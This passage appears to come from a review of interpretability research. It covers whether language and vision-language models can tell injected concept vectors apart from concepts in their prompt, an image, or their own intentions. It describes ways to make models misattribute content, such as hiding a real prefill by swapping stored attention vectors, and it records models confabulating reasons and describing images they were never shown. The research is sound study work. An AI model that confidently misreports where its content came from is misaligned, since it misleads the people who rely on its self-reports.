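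But the model can succeed without recognizing that the concept was injected. Without an injection, it would presumably answer with something the sentence suggested, such as "time", and it may mistake "bread" for another such association. The experiment cannot reveal this mistake because it has no trials in which the text is the true source.

The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. Lindsey noticed informally that the Opus models did substantially worse when he removed "Answer immediately". He therefore treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is.

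### The gaslight condition

Singh and colleagues added trials in which the text is the true source of the concept. In what they call the gaslight condition, they left the activations unchanged and added statements to the prompt that push the model toward a concept. For "sushi", they might write that the model is obsessed with sushi, that sushi is the key to happiness, or that the model must find a way to mention it in every response. They wrote 18 templates of this kind and used 32 concepts, from olives and football to justice and vagueness. On other trials they injected vectors for the same concepts, and on normal trials they did neither.

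They tested the models with two sets of answers. In the two-option version, which follows Lindsey, the prompt explains that the researcher will inject a thought on half the trials. The model must begin its answer with one number if it believes a thought was injected and another if it doesn't. On gaslight trials, the correct answer is that there was no injection. In the three-option version, the prompt explains that the researcher will inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt to make the model talk about a certain word on another third, and do nothing on the rest, and the model must say which type of trial it is in. In both versions, the model should also name the concept if it reports a manipulation.

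Singh and colleagues wrote each version both as plain instructions and as a short conversation in which the model has already said "Ok". They also randomized the order of the options, because models are often sensitive to it. Because Claude's activations are not accessible outside Anthropic, they tested four open models instead: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B.

They made their concept vectors much as Lindsey did, but recorded the activation on the concept word itself. For the Llama and Qwen models, they scaled each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the injection strength. They skipped this scaling for Gemma because its activations are very large, so a strength of 2 is not comparable between Gemma and the other models.

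They injected the vector at the tokens of the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For most models they injected it only there, because continuing while the model wrote made its output unintelligible. The exception was Gemma, where injecting into the prompt alone had no effect on the output, so they continued the injection through its answer, as Lindsey had done.

The choice of injection strength matters for interpreting the results. Singh and colleagues tried a range of layers and strengths for each model and reported the setting at which it detected injections most accurately. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was layer 2 with a strength of 2 in both versions of the test. They describe the gaslight prompts as matched to the injections, but only the concepts match. They did not set the injection strength to push the model toward sushi about as hard as the corresponding prompt did.

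### How the models answered

When given two options, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma both showed the pattern that Lindsey found in Claude. They rarely reported an injection on normal trials and reported one more often on injected trials. Gemma did this only with the conversational prompt. Singh and colleagues remark that if such results demonstrate introspection, Llama 3.1 70B is substantially more introspective than the Claude models.

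But both models also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma did so on 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of the trials that really had an injection. Llama 3.1 8B resembled the larger Llama model on normal and injected trials, though less clearly. Qwen almost never reported an injection in any condition.

The wording of the prompt might partly explain these mistakes. It specified that injections would occur on half the trials but did not mention manipulation of the text. If a model detects that something is pushing it toward sushi, "injected thought" is the closest description available. The three-option version avoids this problem by including the correct description.

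The models still failed, though in different ways. With the plain instructions, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. With the conversational prompt, it reported a manipulation on 77.8% of injected trials, correctly calling it an injection on 40.2% of them and wrongly calling it a prompt manipulation on 37.6%. Llama 3.1 8B guessed on both kinds of manipulated trial. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen reported manipulations on at most 7.7% of manipulated trials and did not distinguish between the two kinds. Results for injections also varied greatly between concepts.

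The three-option results for Gemma and Qwen mainly show poor detection, because a model that rarely notices a manipulation has few chances to attribute one correctly. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case of failed attribution, since it detects most injections but misattributes many of them.

Llama 3.1 70B's failure is odd, because on gaslight trials the evidence was in its prompt. The model could have checked whether the prompt contained statements about being obsessed with something. If it did, the prompt was the likely source, and if the model's state was unusual but the prompt contained no such statements, an injection was more likely. Psychologists believe people usually judge the source of a memory by this kind of inference from available evidence. The model apparently didn't make the inference reliably, perhaps because it lacks the necessary information about its own state, or because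 it has the information but doesn't compare it with the text. The test doesn't distinguish these explanations.

The choice of layer may also have made attribution harder. When a concept is injected at layer 2, almost the whole network processes it together with the surrounding words, much as it would process content from the prompt. A concept injected at a later layer misses some of the earlier processing that content from the text normally goes through, which could be a clue to its source. Singh and colleagues chose their settings for good detection, and those settings may not be the best for recognizing where a concept came from.

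### A confusion table worked by hand

A confusion table lists the true conditions in its rows and the model's answers in its columns. The example below has 100 trials in each condition. The row for injected trials uses the figures for Llama 3.1 70B with the conversational prompt, rounded to whole numbers. The other two rows are invented for illustration, and the gaslight row is identical to the injected one.

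| True condition | Answers "injection" | Answers "prompt manipulation" | Answers "control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 40 | 38 | 22 |
| Gaslight | 40 | 38 | 22 |
| Normal | 2 | 3 | 95 |

To measure whether the model notices a manipulation at all, add the first two columns together. The model reports a manipulation on 78 of the 100 injected trials and on 5 of the 100 normal ones. Ferrara's formula for AUROC, in which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, gives

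½ + (0.78 − 0.05)/2 = 0.865

so the model is good at telling injected trials from normal ones.

Attribution concerns only the trials on which the model correctly reported a manipulation. There are 78 of these in the injected row and 78 in the gaslight row, or 156 in total. The model named the right source on 40 of the injected trials and 38 of the gaslight trials:

(40 + 38)/156 = 50%

The model detects more than three quarters of the manipulations, but its answers about which one took place are no better than chance.

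The model is right on 40 + 38 + 95 = 173 of 300 trials, or 58%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. All of this advantage comes from telling normal trials from manipulated ones, so the overall accuracy is not evidence that the model can tell an injected concept from one suggested by the text.

The injected row alone can also be misleading. If the model answered "injection" on all 78 trials it noticed in each row, it would seem to attribute injections perfectly, but it would be wrong about every gaslight trial it noticed, and its accuracy would still be 50%. An even split in the injected row doesn't prove that the model is guessing, either. If the gaslight row were 10, 68 and 22, the model would be right on 108 of the 156 noticed trials, or 69%. It would still call about half of the injections prompt manipulations, but it would make the opposite mistake much less often.

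The difference between the rows is therefore what matters. In both rows of the table above, the model labels 51% of the manipulations it notices as "injection", so the difference is zero. In the modified example, the rates are 51% and 13%, a difference of 38 percentage points.

Even a large difference could be misleading if one manipulation disturbs the model more than the other. A model that could detect only the size of a disturbance might label large ones "prompt manipulation" and small ones "injection". If the gaslight prompts had the stronger effect, it would pass the test without detecting the source of either disturbance. Singh and colleagues did not match the strength of the two manipulations. The models they tested failed anyway, but a model that passed would have to pass again with matched strengths.

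### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect generic anomaly detection. On this view, a model reports an injected thought because something is irregular, and it has no specific sensitivity to changes in its activations. They also argue that even passing the three-option test would not show introspection in the sense they care about.

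They set two conditions for it. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal information that the input does not reveal. They show that some other tests of self-knowledge do not meet this condition. In one, models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations, but simple classifiers that see only the input predict them about as well. Injection tests meet the condition by design, because the text is the same on normal and injected trials.

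The second condition is second-order computation, which means the model must represent something about its own representations, such as the fact that one of them has been manipulated. Using or reacting to a representation is not enough. A model uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to one between computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

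Their main argument is a counterexample, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds some threshold. In the earlier three-number example, the injection changed the activation from (6, 8, 0), which has length 10, to (12, 8, 8), which has length 16.5, so a rule with a threshold of 13 would detect it. The rule's report would be accurate and would depend causally on the internal state, but nothing in the rule represents a thought or represents the state as belonging to the system. A model could contain a more complicated version of this rule, and its answers might look just like those of a model that monitors itself.

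Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that behavior alone can never settle the question. Researchers would also need evidence about the mechanism, particularly evidence that self-monitoring is separate from the processing it monitors. Research on people provides examples of such evidence. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at judging when their own answers are right, and disturbing certain prefrontal regions can impair people's confidence judgments without affecting their performance. In a language model, a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it as information about the model, for instance to express more doubt, and researchers should be able to distinguish what it represents from the cue that triggers it.

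This standard is stricter than source attribution requires. Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations. They set aside theories on which people infer their own mental states the same way they infer other people's, and say this kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve. The psychological theory of source monitoring also relies on inference. If a model searched its prompt for suspicious statements, found none and concluded that its thought about sushi must have been injected, it would have attributed the thought correctly, but it might still fail the second condition.

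They also acknowledge a difficulty with their test. For any injection, some prompt would probably produce a similar internal state, so it may not be possible to distinguish injections from prompts in general. A transformer might still be able to tell them apart, however. Even if a prompt and an injection produced identical activations at one position, the words of the prompt would have their own activations at earlier positions, which the model could access through attention.

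*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* responds that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, so the two are not alternatives. The study adopts Lindsey's criteria, which do exclude a model that translates the change straight into an answer. As evidence against such a shortcut, it cites interventions on attention heads in which a model that had information about an injection's location often still failed to report an injection.

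This is a reasonable account of what should count as introspection, but it doesn't help with attribution. The researchers keep the text the same with and without an injection, so any change the model could notice between the two comes from their internal intervention. A model that detects changes of any origin would do as well on their task as one that recognizes internal interventions. To distinguish between these two abilities, researchers must also change the text.

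### Writing the concept into the text instead

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* includes a control that separates injected concepts from those suggested by the text. In the main task, the prompt listed ten labeled words, and the researchers either injected a concept vector at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". In the control, they injected nothing and instead replaced one of the ten words with either the name of the concept or a random word from the model's vocabulary. If the models had been responding to the concept regardless of its source, they should have picked out the written word too.

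They did not. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model named the affected position when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order.

| Model | Concept injected | Concept word written | Random word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.34 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.63 | 9.55 | 9.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.16 | 3.17 | 2.09 |

The researchers repeated the control with letters and number words as labels, and with each set of labels in shuffled order. Accuracy stayed between 0.87% and 11.13%, and the concept word had no consistent advantage over the random one. The low rates are not due to small samples or weak concepts, because each condition had about 30,000 trials per model and the researchers took the concepts from a pool of 300 that each model had located most accurately under injection.

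A second control used random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. The models named the right position on 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of trials, in the order of the table, and they named any position about as rarely as they did without an injection. The study presents this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large enough deviation. The result does count against at least the simplest form of the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, because a random vector would lengthen an activation about as much as a concept vector does.

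Neither control tests what happens on gaslight trials. The ten words in each list aren't particularly related, so a new word such as "justice" doesn't stand out, and an anomaly detector would have little reason to respond to it. The gaslight prompts, by contrast, are deliberately strange and direct the model's attention to one concept above everything else.

The manipulations also differ greatly in size. In the main task, the researchers injected vectors three to six times as long as the activations that received them. A written word produces an activation of ordinary size, so the control compares a very strong internal signal with a weak textual one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* concludes only that the results favor the explanation that the models detect unusual activations over one based purely on the words, and that they do not measure whether the models detect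 anomalies of meaning more generally.

There is also direct evidence that models can mistake conspicuous text for an injection. In a variant of Godet's test that used typos, models picked the misspelled sentence even more often than an injected one. These were larger models, and they had to pick a sentence, so the result doesn't contradict the control. But it suggests that the written concept words went unreported because they were unremarkable, not because the models knew they were reading them.

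The control therefore shows only that mentioning a concept in the text is not enough to make the model report an injection. This does not answer Singh and colleagues, because text that pushes the model hard toward the concept can produce such a report. Both findings, and the failure of random directions, would fit a detector that responds to recognizable content much stronger than the context warrants, whatever the cause. Injected concepts and obsessive prompts would both trigger it, while an isolated word would be too weak and a random direction would have no recognizable content.

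Researchers could test this explanation by combining the two experiments. They could place a gaslight statement in one of the ten positions, inject a concept at another, and adjust the injection until both affect the model's representation of the concept about equally. They would then ask the model which position had been altered internally and which contained the manipulative text. If the model responded only to how strongly the concept was represented, it would confuse the two positions about half the time.

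## Telling an injected concept from something seen in an image

Images make it easier to compare injected content with content that comes from the context. A gaslight prompt needs strange sentences to push a model toward sushi, but a photograph of sushi introduces the concept without instructions. An experimenter can also change the picture while keeping the prompt's text the same. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used images in this way to test whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, can distinguish an injected concept from one shown in an image.

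In a vision-language model, the vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which enter the language model at their own token positions. Gemma-3-27B uses 256 image tokens for each picture. These tokens pass through the same layers as the words, and attention carries information from them to later words. An experimenter can therefore inject a concept at the token positions of either the answer or the image.

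### An answer in three fields

The standard prompt states that a researcher injects thoughts on some trials and that "an injected thought is separate from the image you are shown". The model then fills in three fields: SEEN (one word for the main object in the image), INJECTED ("yes" or "no"), and THOUGHT (one word for the injected thought). A word that is correct for SEEN can therefore be wrong for THOUGHT, and vice versa.

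Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 150 concepts that are easy to picture, such as volcanoes, accordions and seahorses, and made a picture of each with an image generator. Without any injection, Gemma named 147 of the 150 pictures correctly. They chose each model's layer and injection strength using 50 of the concepts and kept the other 100 to check the result. There were five conditions, in which X is the injected concept and Y an unrelated object:

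- No injection: the model sees a neutral image or a picture of X.
- Blank image: the experimenters inject X where the model writes its answer, and the image is plain gray.
- Conflict: they inject X in the same way, but the image shows Y.
- Image injection: they inject X at the image tokens.
- Random: they add a random direction instead of a concept vector.

Injection strength here is relative to the length of the activation, so at a strength of 0.2 the added vector is one fifth as long.

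A report is clean if the model answers "yes" under INJECTED, names X under THOUGHT and does not name X under SEEN. The model must therefore detect the injection, identify the concept and attribute it to the right source. A word counts as a match for X if a small language model judges it closer in meaning to X than to any of the other 149 concepts. This test is lenient, since it accepts "loyalty" for a dog, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also count how often the model gives the exact word.

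### Results with a blank image

Gemma gave a clean report in 34.7% of trials with a blank image, at layer 37 and strength 0.2. The comparison with the first-word prompt showed that steering alone explains few of these correct answers, and there were only 3 false alarms in 972 trials. The clean rate was 33.0% on the 100 held-out concepts, so the result does not depend on tuning the layer and strength to particular words.

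None of the other five models showed a similar ability. The table gives percentages of trials, which used a blank image in every column except the last.

| Model | Reports an injection | Clean report | Exact word | Exact word, steering only | Names X as seen | Clean report with Y visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
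| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | – | 48.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Four of the five models named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts than under steering alone. LLaVA did not follow the format of the steering-only prompt, so its 5.3% has no baseline. The table gives little evidence about whether larger models do better, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters than Gemma but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, and its figures come from just 50 concepts.

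Gemma also made many source errors. In another 22.7% of the blank-image trials, it named the injected concept under SEEN, although the picture was plain gray. A clean report excludes this error, so these trials don't overlap with the clean reports. Together the two groups make up 57% of all trials, and Gemma put the concept in the wrong field in about 40% of those.

People may make similar errors for a similar reason. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) found that imagined and perceived signals mix in the brain, and that people judge whether something is real by how strong the signal is. Gemma was also more likely to report an injected concept as visible when the injection was stronger.

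Gemma rarely made the opposite error under the standard prompt. When it saw a picture of X with no injection, it almost always named X as seen and reported no injected thought. It therefore treated an injected apple differently from a visible one. Singh and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in text models and did not find it. However, the trials also differ in their images, which are blank when a concept is injected and show an object when it is not. A model could do well by reporting a thought only when the image is blank, without knowing where the concept came from.

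### When the image shows another object

The conflict trials test this possibility by injecting a concept while an object, Y, is visible. With Y in the picture, Gemma's clean reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7% and its detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, though it still usually named Y correctly. Clean reports also fell with 108 real photographs from COCO, a standard collection of labeled pictures, from 41.7% on a blank image to 1.9%.

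These results suggest that Gemma's success depended heavily, but not entirely, on the image being blank. For injections at layer 33, its detection rate stayed at about 45% when the image showed an object, and it correctly named both the object and the injected concept in 9% of trials. But even with a blank image, it gave few clean reports at that layer (8.0%).

The answer format may also hide some source errors in conflict trials. SEEN allows only one word, so a model that treated both a laptop and an injected airplane as visible would probably name just the laptop. This might explain why LLaVA's clean reports rose from 6.7% to 16.0% when an object was visible. On a blank image, LLaVA named the injected concept as seen in almost half of the trials. A real object could move the injected word from SEEN to THOUGHT, which would count as a clean report even if the model was no better at identifying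 the source. LLaVA also raised 28 false alarms on the 150 concept pictures.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected X while showing Gemma a picture of X, so the concept had two true sources. Gemma identified X as something it saw in 87–99% of these trials, but also reported it as an injected thought in only about 1% of trials at layer 37 and 9–13% at layer 33.

### Ordinary pictures reported as injected thoughts

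Gemma's low false-alarm rate depended on the prompt. One paraphrase of the prompt described an experiment on self-monitoring in which researchers sometimes insert a concept into the model's activations and the model "separately" sees an image. Under this prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of the concept pictures without any injection. The thoughts it named were associations with the visible object, such as "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL made the same mistake under the standard prompt, reporting an injection on every concept picture and naming thoughts such as "ripe" for an apple.

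These answers are wrong about the injection, but "loyalty" is not visible in a picture of a dog either. The association comes from both the picture and the model's training. The format has no field for the model's own thoughts, so a model that produces such an association has no better place to report it. The two-option test by Singh and colleagues had a similar problem. Still, the model could have answered "no" and "none", as Gemma did under the standard prompt.

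Gemma also seemed to do better in conflict trials with the paraphrase. At layer 37, Gemma correctly named both the visible object and the injected concept in 21.3% of them. But it would have reported some thought on nearly every picture even without an injection, so the injection may only have changed which word it gave.

### How wording changes the reported source

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the blank-image test with several other prompts, keeping the layer at 37 and the strength at 0.2. The table gives Gemma's results as percentages of trials.

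| Prompt | Clean report | Names X as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| Adds that most trials have no injection | 20.7 | 24.7 |
| Omits the sentence separating thoughts from the image | 10.0 | 65 |
| Asks for INJECTED before SEEN | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Uses an introduction adapted from Lindsey | 0.0 | 52.0 |

The sentence about separation doesn't indicate whether an injection took place on a particular trial. Yet without it, Gemma said the injected concept was visible in nearly two thirds of trials. Reporting an airplane in a blank gray image would still be wrong, even though the missing sentence might have left it unclear what counts as a thought. Gemma can therefore attribute the same injection to either source, depending on how the researchers describe the task.

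When asked for INJECTED first, Gemma stopped reporting injections altogether and named the concept as seen slightly less often than before. This may be because the vector needs a few tokens to take effect, which writing the SEEN field first would normally provide. To test this, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the model write up to 11 tokens under injection before it answered INJECTED, but clean reports stayed at 0.7%. Adding a "yes"-favoring direction at a later layer recovered many of the missing reports, so the concept was still available.

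The order might also matter because once the model has written under SEEN that it sees nothing, it has ruled out the image as a source, and an injected thought becomes the most likely explanation for the concept. Psychologists describe this kind of inference in people, but the study doesn't directly test for it in Gemma.

With any combination of field order and the sentence about separation, Gemma had no false alarms in 62 trials without an injection, so the prompts did not just change how willing it was to say "yes". Researchers who had tried only the introduction adapted from Lindsey would have concluded that Gemma cannot report injected thoughts at all, so a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

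### Injecting a concept into the image tokens

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues needed a different kind of vector to inject concepts at the image tokens. When they added vectors made from text there, Gemma never named the concept. At high strength, Gemma reported an injection about as often with these vectors (50%) as with random directions (49%). It then often claimed to see a default object, such as a cat, and made up a matching thought, such as "curiosity".

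The researchers therefore made visual concept vectors. They averaged the activations at the image tokens for a picture of X and subtracted the average over all the concept pictures. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, had used a similar method to change the colors that models reported in photographs. They replaced the vector for the real color with the vector for another. Three models then named the new color in 85–96% of attempts, but Savietto and colleagues did not ask them where the color came from.

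When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma a blank image and added visual concept vectors at layer 21, the model reported seeing the injected concept in 47–49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. When they injected inside the vision encoder instead, Gemma reported seeing the concept in up to 43% of trials and never reported an injection.

Random directions at the image tokens had the opposite effect. Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials and never named X as seen. This suggests that it can detect a meaningless disturbance in the image tokens but treats a recognizable concept there as part of the picture. However, the 46% comes from a strength of 0.8, while the concept vectors had a strength of 0.2, so part of the difference may be due to the size of the disturbance.

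The model is unlikely to detect that the concept it calls "seen" was never in the picture. It can reread the words of a prompt, but it can access the picture only through the image tokens, which the experimenters have altered. One remaining clue is that the experimenters add the vector to all 256 image tokens, whereas a real object usually fills only part of a picture. Gemma apparently didn't use this clue.

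The type of vector may matter as well as the position. When the researchers added visual vectors where Gemma writes its answer, the model could report them as thoughts. At layer 29, the clean rate was 6.7% for visual vectors and 5.3% for text vectors. At layer 37, it was 4.7% for visual vectors and 34.7% for text vectors.

### Injected objects in ordinary captions

In all the tests so far, the model was told about injected thoughts. To see whether injections also affect ordinary descriptions, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paired each of the 108 COCO photographs with a concept X that was not among its labels. They asked Gemma either to caption the image in one sentence or to say whether there was an X in it.

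When a visual vector for X was injected at the image tokens with a strength of 0.2, 87% of captions mentioned X. No caption mentioned X when there was no injection, or when a random direction or a different concept was injected. When X was injected at the same strength where the model writes, only 5% of captions mentioned it.

The answers to the yes-or-no question changed much less. Gemma answered that the absent object was present in 7% of photographs without an injection and 12–19% with one. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction caused a similar increase, so the effect was not specific to X. A test using only yes-or-no questions would therefore have missed most of the errors that appeared in captions. Gemma evidently doesn't use a single representation of what is in the image for both tasks.

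Vision-language models also describe absent objects without outside interference, a problem known as object hallucination. The caption results show that a model can describe an internally activated concept as if it were visible, which is one way this could happen. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether natural hallucinations arise this way.

Other research suggests that many natural hallucinations do not involve a representation of the absent object at the image tokens. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied natural hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens that the model attended to most as it named an object. These tokens decoded to the object's name or something close to it when the object was real, but not when it was hallucinated. An injection at the image tokens, by contrast, puts a strong representation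 of the absent object there.

Wang and colleagues then masked the same parts of the image and had the model describe it again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared from the description, which suggests that the model had misidentified something unclear, such as a blurry round shape that it called a bowl. In the rest, the object remained, apparently because it fit the scene, as when a model mentions a microwave because kitchens usually have one. These errors are closer to the source errors in the injection experiments, since the model reports content from its learned associations as if it came from the image.

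Image tokens may still contribute to natural hallucinations. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) found that objects missing from an image were only weakly represented in the image tokens. But when they removed a hallucinated object's direction from those tokens, the object disappeared from 83% of captions in one model and 86% in another. The same edit removed correctly described objects in only 16% and 7% of cases. A trace too weak for the logit lens to pick out as the most likely word could therefore still help cause a hallucination. The injections would then exaggerate a real process, though these results come from older models, not Gemma.

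Models sometimes falsely report seeing an image when the prompt contains no image tokens. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images but left the images out of the prompt. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. These descriptions could only have come from the wording of the question and what the models had learned in training.

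### Telling an image from its caption

Models do much better when both possible sources are in the prompt. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 models an image with a caption that described a different scene, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. They call the ability to answer correctly source-modality monitoring. Their score, selectivity, is

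S = (T − N)/(T + N)

where T is the number of answers based on the requested source and N the number based on the other one. If 90 of 100 answers use the right source, the score is 0.8. A model that ignores which source the question asks about scores 0, and one that always uses the wrong source scores −1.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Smaller models often did worse, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. The best models can therefore follow a question about sources, so misunderstanding such questions is unlikely to explain the errors that a larger Gemma model made in the injection experiments.

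To learn how models tell the two sources apart, Hua and colleagues changed the markers that label the image and the caption in the prompt. Removing the markers lowered the scores of the three models they studied most closely, but not to zero. Swapping them, so that the word "Caption" came before the image, did not make the models reverse their answers. In both cases, accuracy stayed high on questions about the image but fell to about chance on questions about the caption. A simple classifier could tell image tokens from text tokens almost perfectly before the language model had processed either, so image tokens are recognizable without a label. A caption looks like any other text, so models depend more on its label.

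This may explain why Gemma reports seeing concepts that were injected at the image tokens. If a model judges where content came from partly by the kind of token that holds it, it will attribute anything in an image token to the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also reported seeing some concepts that were injected where it writes its answer.

Most of these experiments changed only the prompt, but Hua and colleagues also intervened on activations. They trained two vectors, one for the image and one for the caption, to make a model answer from the wrong source. When they added the vectors at the markers in the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity fell almost to −1. The model still described something in its prompt, but it described the caption's content when asked about the image, and the image's content when asked about the caption. These vectors changed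 the apparent source of content already in the prompt, whereas concept injection adds new content whose source the model has to identify.

Models have more trouble when one of the sources is memory, which has no tokens or markers of its own. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures that contradict common knowledge and told them either to use only the image or to ignore it. The models did not reliably follow either instruction. One counted four legs on a horse that had an abnormal number, and when told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, it still answered that watermelons are red on the outside.

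## Telling an injected concept from the model's own intention, inference or memory

A model can reread its prompt to check whether a concept came from the text. It can't check its own intentions, inferences and memories this way, because they exist only in its activations and weights. This makes them harder for the model to tell apart from an injected concept, and harder for experimenters to control.

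### Claiming a word that someone else wrote

When someone prefills a word in a model's reply, the model can judge whether it intended that word in two ways. It can reread the prompt and infer what it would have written, or it can refer back to what it computed before the reply began, including its prediction of the next word. Lindsey treats this prediction as the model's intention because an assistant normally outputs the word it predicts for its own turn.

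Lindsey used his prefill experiment to test whether models refer back in this way. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. Claude Opus 4.1 called "bread" an accident, but claimed the word as its own when he had also injected the matching concept into the sentence, as if the model had already had the word in mind.

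The test used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether Opus 4.1 disowned the word. Injecting the matching concept within a certain range of layers made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often. In one trial, it made up such an odd reason for saying "bread" that it then backed away from its claim, but in another it confidently defended a more plausible reason.

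Lindsey included three controls:

- He injected the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on a match with the prefilled word and not on the disturbance alone.
- He injected the matching concept after the prefill, on the question about whether the model had meant to say the word. This did not produce a similar effect, so the concept has to be present before the word appears.
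- He asked the model to repeat the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten what it read.

He compared models by how far injecting the matching concept lowered the rate of disowning below the rate with no injection or with an unrelated concept, whichever was lower. The reduction was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

The effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Injections about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at naming injected thoughts, had no such effect. At that depth, the model could presumably name "bread" as the word it had thought about and still call a prefilled "bread" an accident. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether a word was intended. He suggests that certain attention heads might check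 this by comparing the word with the earlier prediction.

The injection might also work without creating an apparent intention, by making the sentence about the clock seem related to bread. "Bread" would then be a reasonable answer when the model reconsiders the sentence. The repetition control shows that the words remained intact, but the model may still have interpreted them differently. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be consulting anything between the raw words and a finished intention.

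In either case, the experimenter causes the source error by supplying both the word and the evidence the model uses to recognize a word as its own. A bank clerk would make the same kind of mistake if a forger had signed the check and also replaced the sample signature on file.

### Replacing the stored request

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested the same idea with activations from ordinary prompts instead of injected vectors. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended tasks, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting. The model tends to settle on a topic before writing its first word. They paired each task with a version that named the topic, such as haggis. After the model answered, they asked it whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

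A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every token, and attention uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored vectors for the open-ended request with those for its partner. A model that had freely chosen to write about pizza, for example, now had a stored request about haggis, and it wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. They produced this error for all eight topics they tried, although for some topics the replacement worked only at certain moments.

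They could also hide a real prefill. When they began the answer to the open-ended request with "Haggis is" or a similar phrase, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56–99% across five topics. Swapping in the stored vectors from the matching request lowered that probability to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the other four.

The replacement worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs to report on the answer, not while writing it. The effect also did not depend on the directions that represent how surprising a text is, so the verdict is not just a reaction to unlikely words.

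G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the replacement also changes what the user appears to have asked for, and an answer about pizza is a poor response to a request about haggis, whatever the model intended. Lindsey's injection left the words of the prompt readable, so it gives somewhat better evidence about intention.

### The same test with a picture

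Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried the prefill test on Gemma-3-27B with images. They asked the model to name the main object in an image, prefilled its answer with either the correct object or an unrelated word, and then asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma accepted the correct object in 97% of trials and rejected the unrelated word in 99%.

Injecting the unrelated concept barely changed this. Gemma accepted the prefilled word in at most 1.3% of trials, whether the injection came before the word or at the image tokens. The injections before the word used strengths of up to 0.4 at layers 29 and 37 of 62, which are on either side of the relative depth that worked best in Opus 4.1.

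This is a little surprising, because injections at image tokens can make Gemma mention absent objects in its captions. But a caption can mention two objects, and this question asked for the main one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that Gemma judged the answer mainly by whether it agreed with the image. Lindsey's question about the word that comes to mind has no correct answer, so his models had less to check the word against.

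The results could therefore differ because of the task or because of the model. Researchers could test this by asking Gemma what a picture reminds it of and prefilling an odd association. If an injection still failed to make Gemma claim the word, the visible object would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

### When a model says the thought might be its own

In some of Lindsey's transcripts, Opus 4.1 questioned the source of a thought without being asked. After he injected "poetry", it reported a thought about language or poetry but was unsure whether this was "truly an injection or just my own awareness of the possibility". After he injected "secrecy", it described a pull toward hidden things and said this might be "just my own reflection on the nature of the task itself".

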